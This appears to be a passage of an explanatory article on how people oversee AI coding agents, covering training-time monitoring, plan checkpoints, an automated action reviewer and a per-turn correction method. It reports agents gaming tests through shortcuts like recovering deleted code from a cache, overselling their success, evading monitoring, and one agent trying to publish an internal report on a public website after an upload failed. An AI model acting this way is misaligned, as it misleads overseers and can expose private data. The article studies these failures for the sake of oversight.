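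While training Composer 2.5, Cursor used monitoring tools that read the agent's steps and found it taking shortcuts that could pass the tests. In one exercise, the agent had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program, and it recovered a deleted function's definition from an old cache file. In another, it decompiled existing code to reconstruct part of a library.

The usage logs can't show how common this is, because Tang and colleagues count a failure only when the developer objects. Baumann and colleagues cite a search by the research organisation Transluce that looked directly for bad behavior in SWE-chat sessions. It found agents overselling their success in 1.8 percent of sessions and seriously evading monitoring in 1.9 percent. Even that search would probably miss the alert example, since the agent's report was true.

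### Using less of the expert's time

At a checkpoint, a person makes a judgement before much work depends on it. In Claude Code, users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run a command. Plans offer more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't prove that users read them more carefully. But a user can spot a wrong goal from one line of a plan, such as "raise the alert threshold", before the agent has done anything. Later checkpoints are less reliable if the person reads only the agent's summary, because developers often catch agents misreporting their work. Checking test results and the actual changes is safer.

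Errors discovered late are easier to undo in reversible environments. If an agent works on a copy of the project, the developer can discard its changes. This does not help once information has left the copy. In one case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. An automated check blocked the attempt, but if it had succeeded, restoring a backup would not have made the report private again.

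That check is part of the automatic mode that Anthropic has made the default for most individual and team users. A model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. In Anthropic's test, the reviewing model blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the model still let 11 percent through. Its performance did not fall as sessions got longer.

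Model reviewers are clearly better than tired people at spotting dangerous commands. There is less evidence that they would catch a wrong goal, and a model that reads the same ambiguous request as the agent may misread it in the same way. Model reviewers don't remove the burden on people either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers' reviewing habits, found no support for the idea that reviewing with AI eliminates the difficulties caused by review volume.

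Another option is to correct only the turn that went wrong, as Cursor did when it trained Composer 2.5. If the agent calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the final reward hardly reflects that one mistake. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the faulty message, in this case a list of the available tools, and computes the model's token probabilities with the hint in view. Cursor then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

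The hint replaces a stronger teacher, since the same model supplies both sets of probabilities. It also avoids 499 labels that would have changed nothing. Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but did not publish a comparison that isolates its effect. The method also requires someone to know which message was wrong and what the agent should have done instead. An error message reveals this when a tool is missing, but a changed alert threshold produces no error message.
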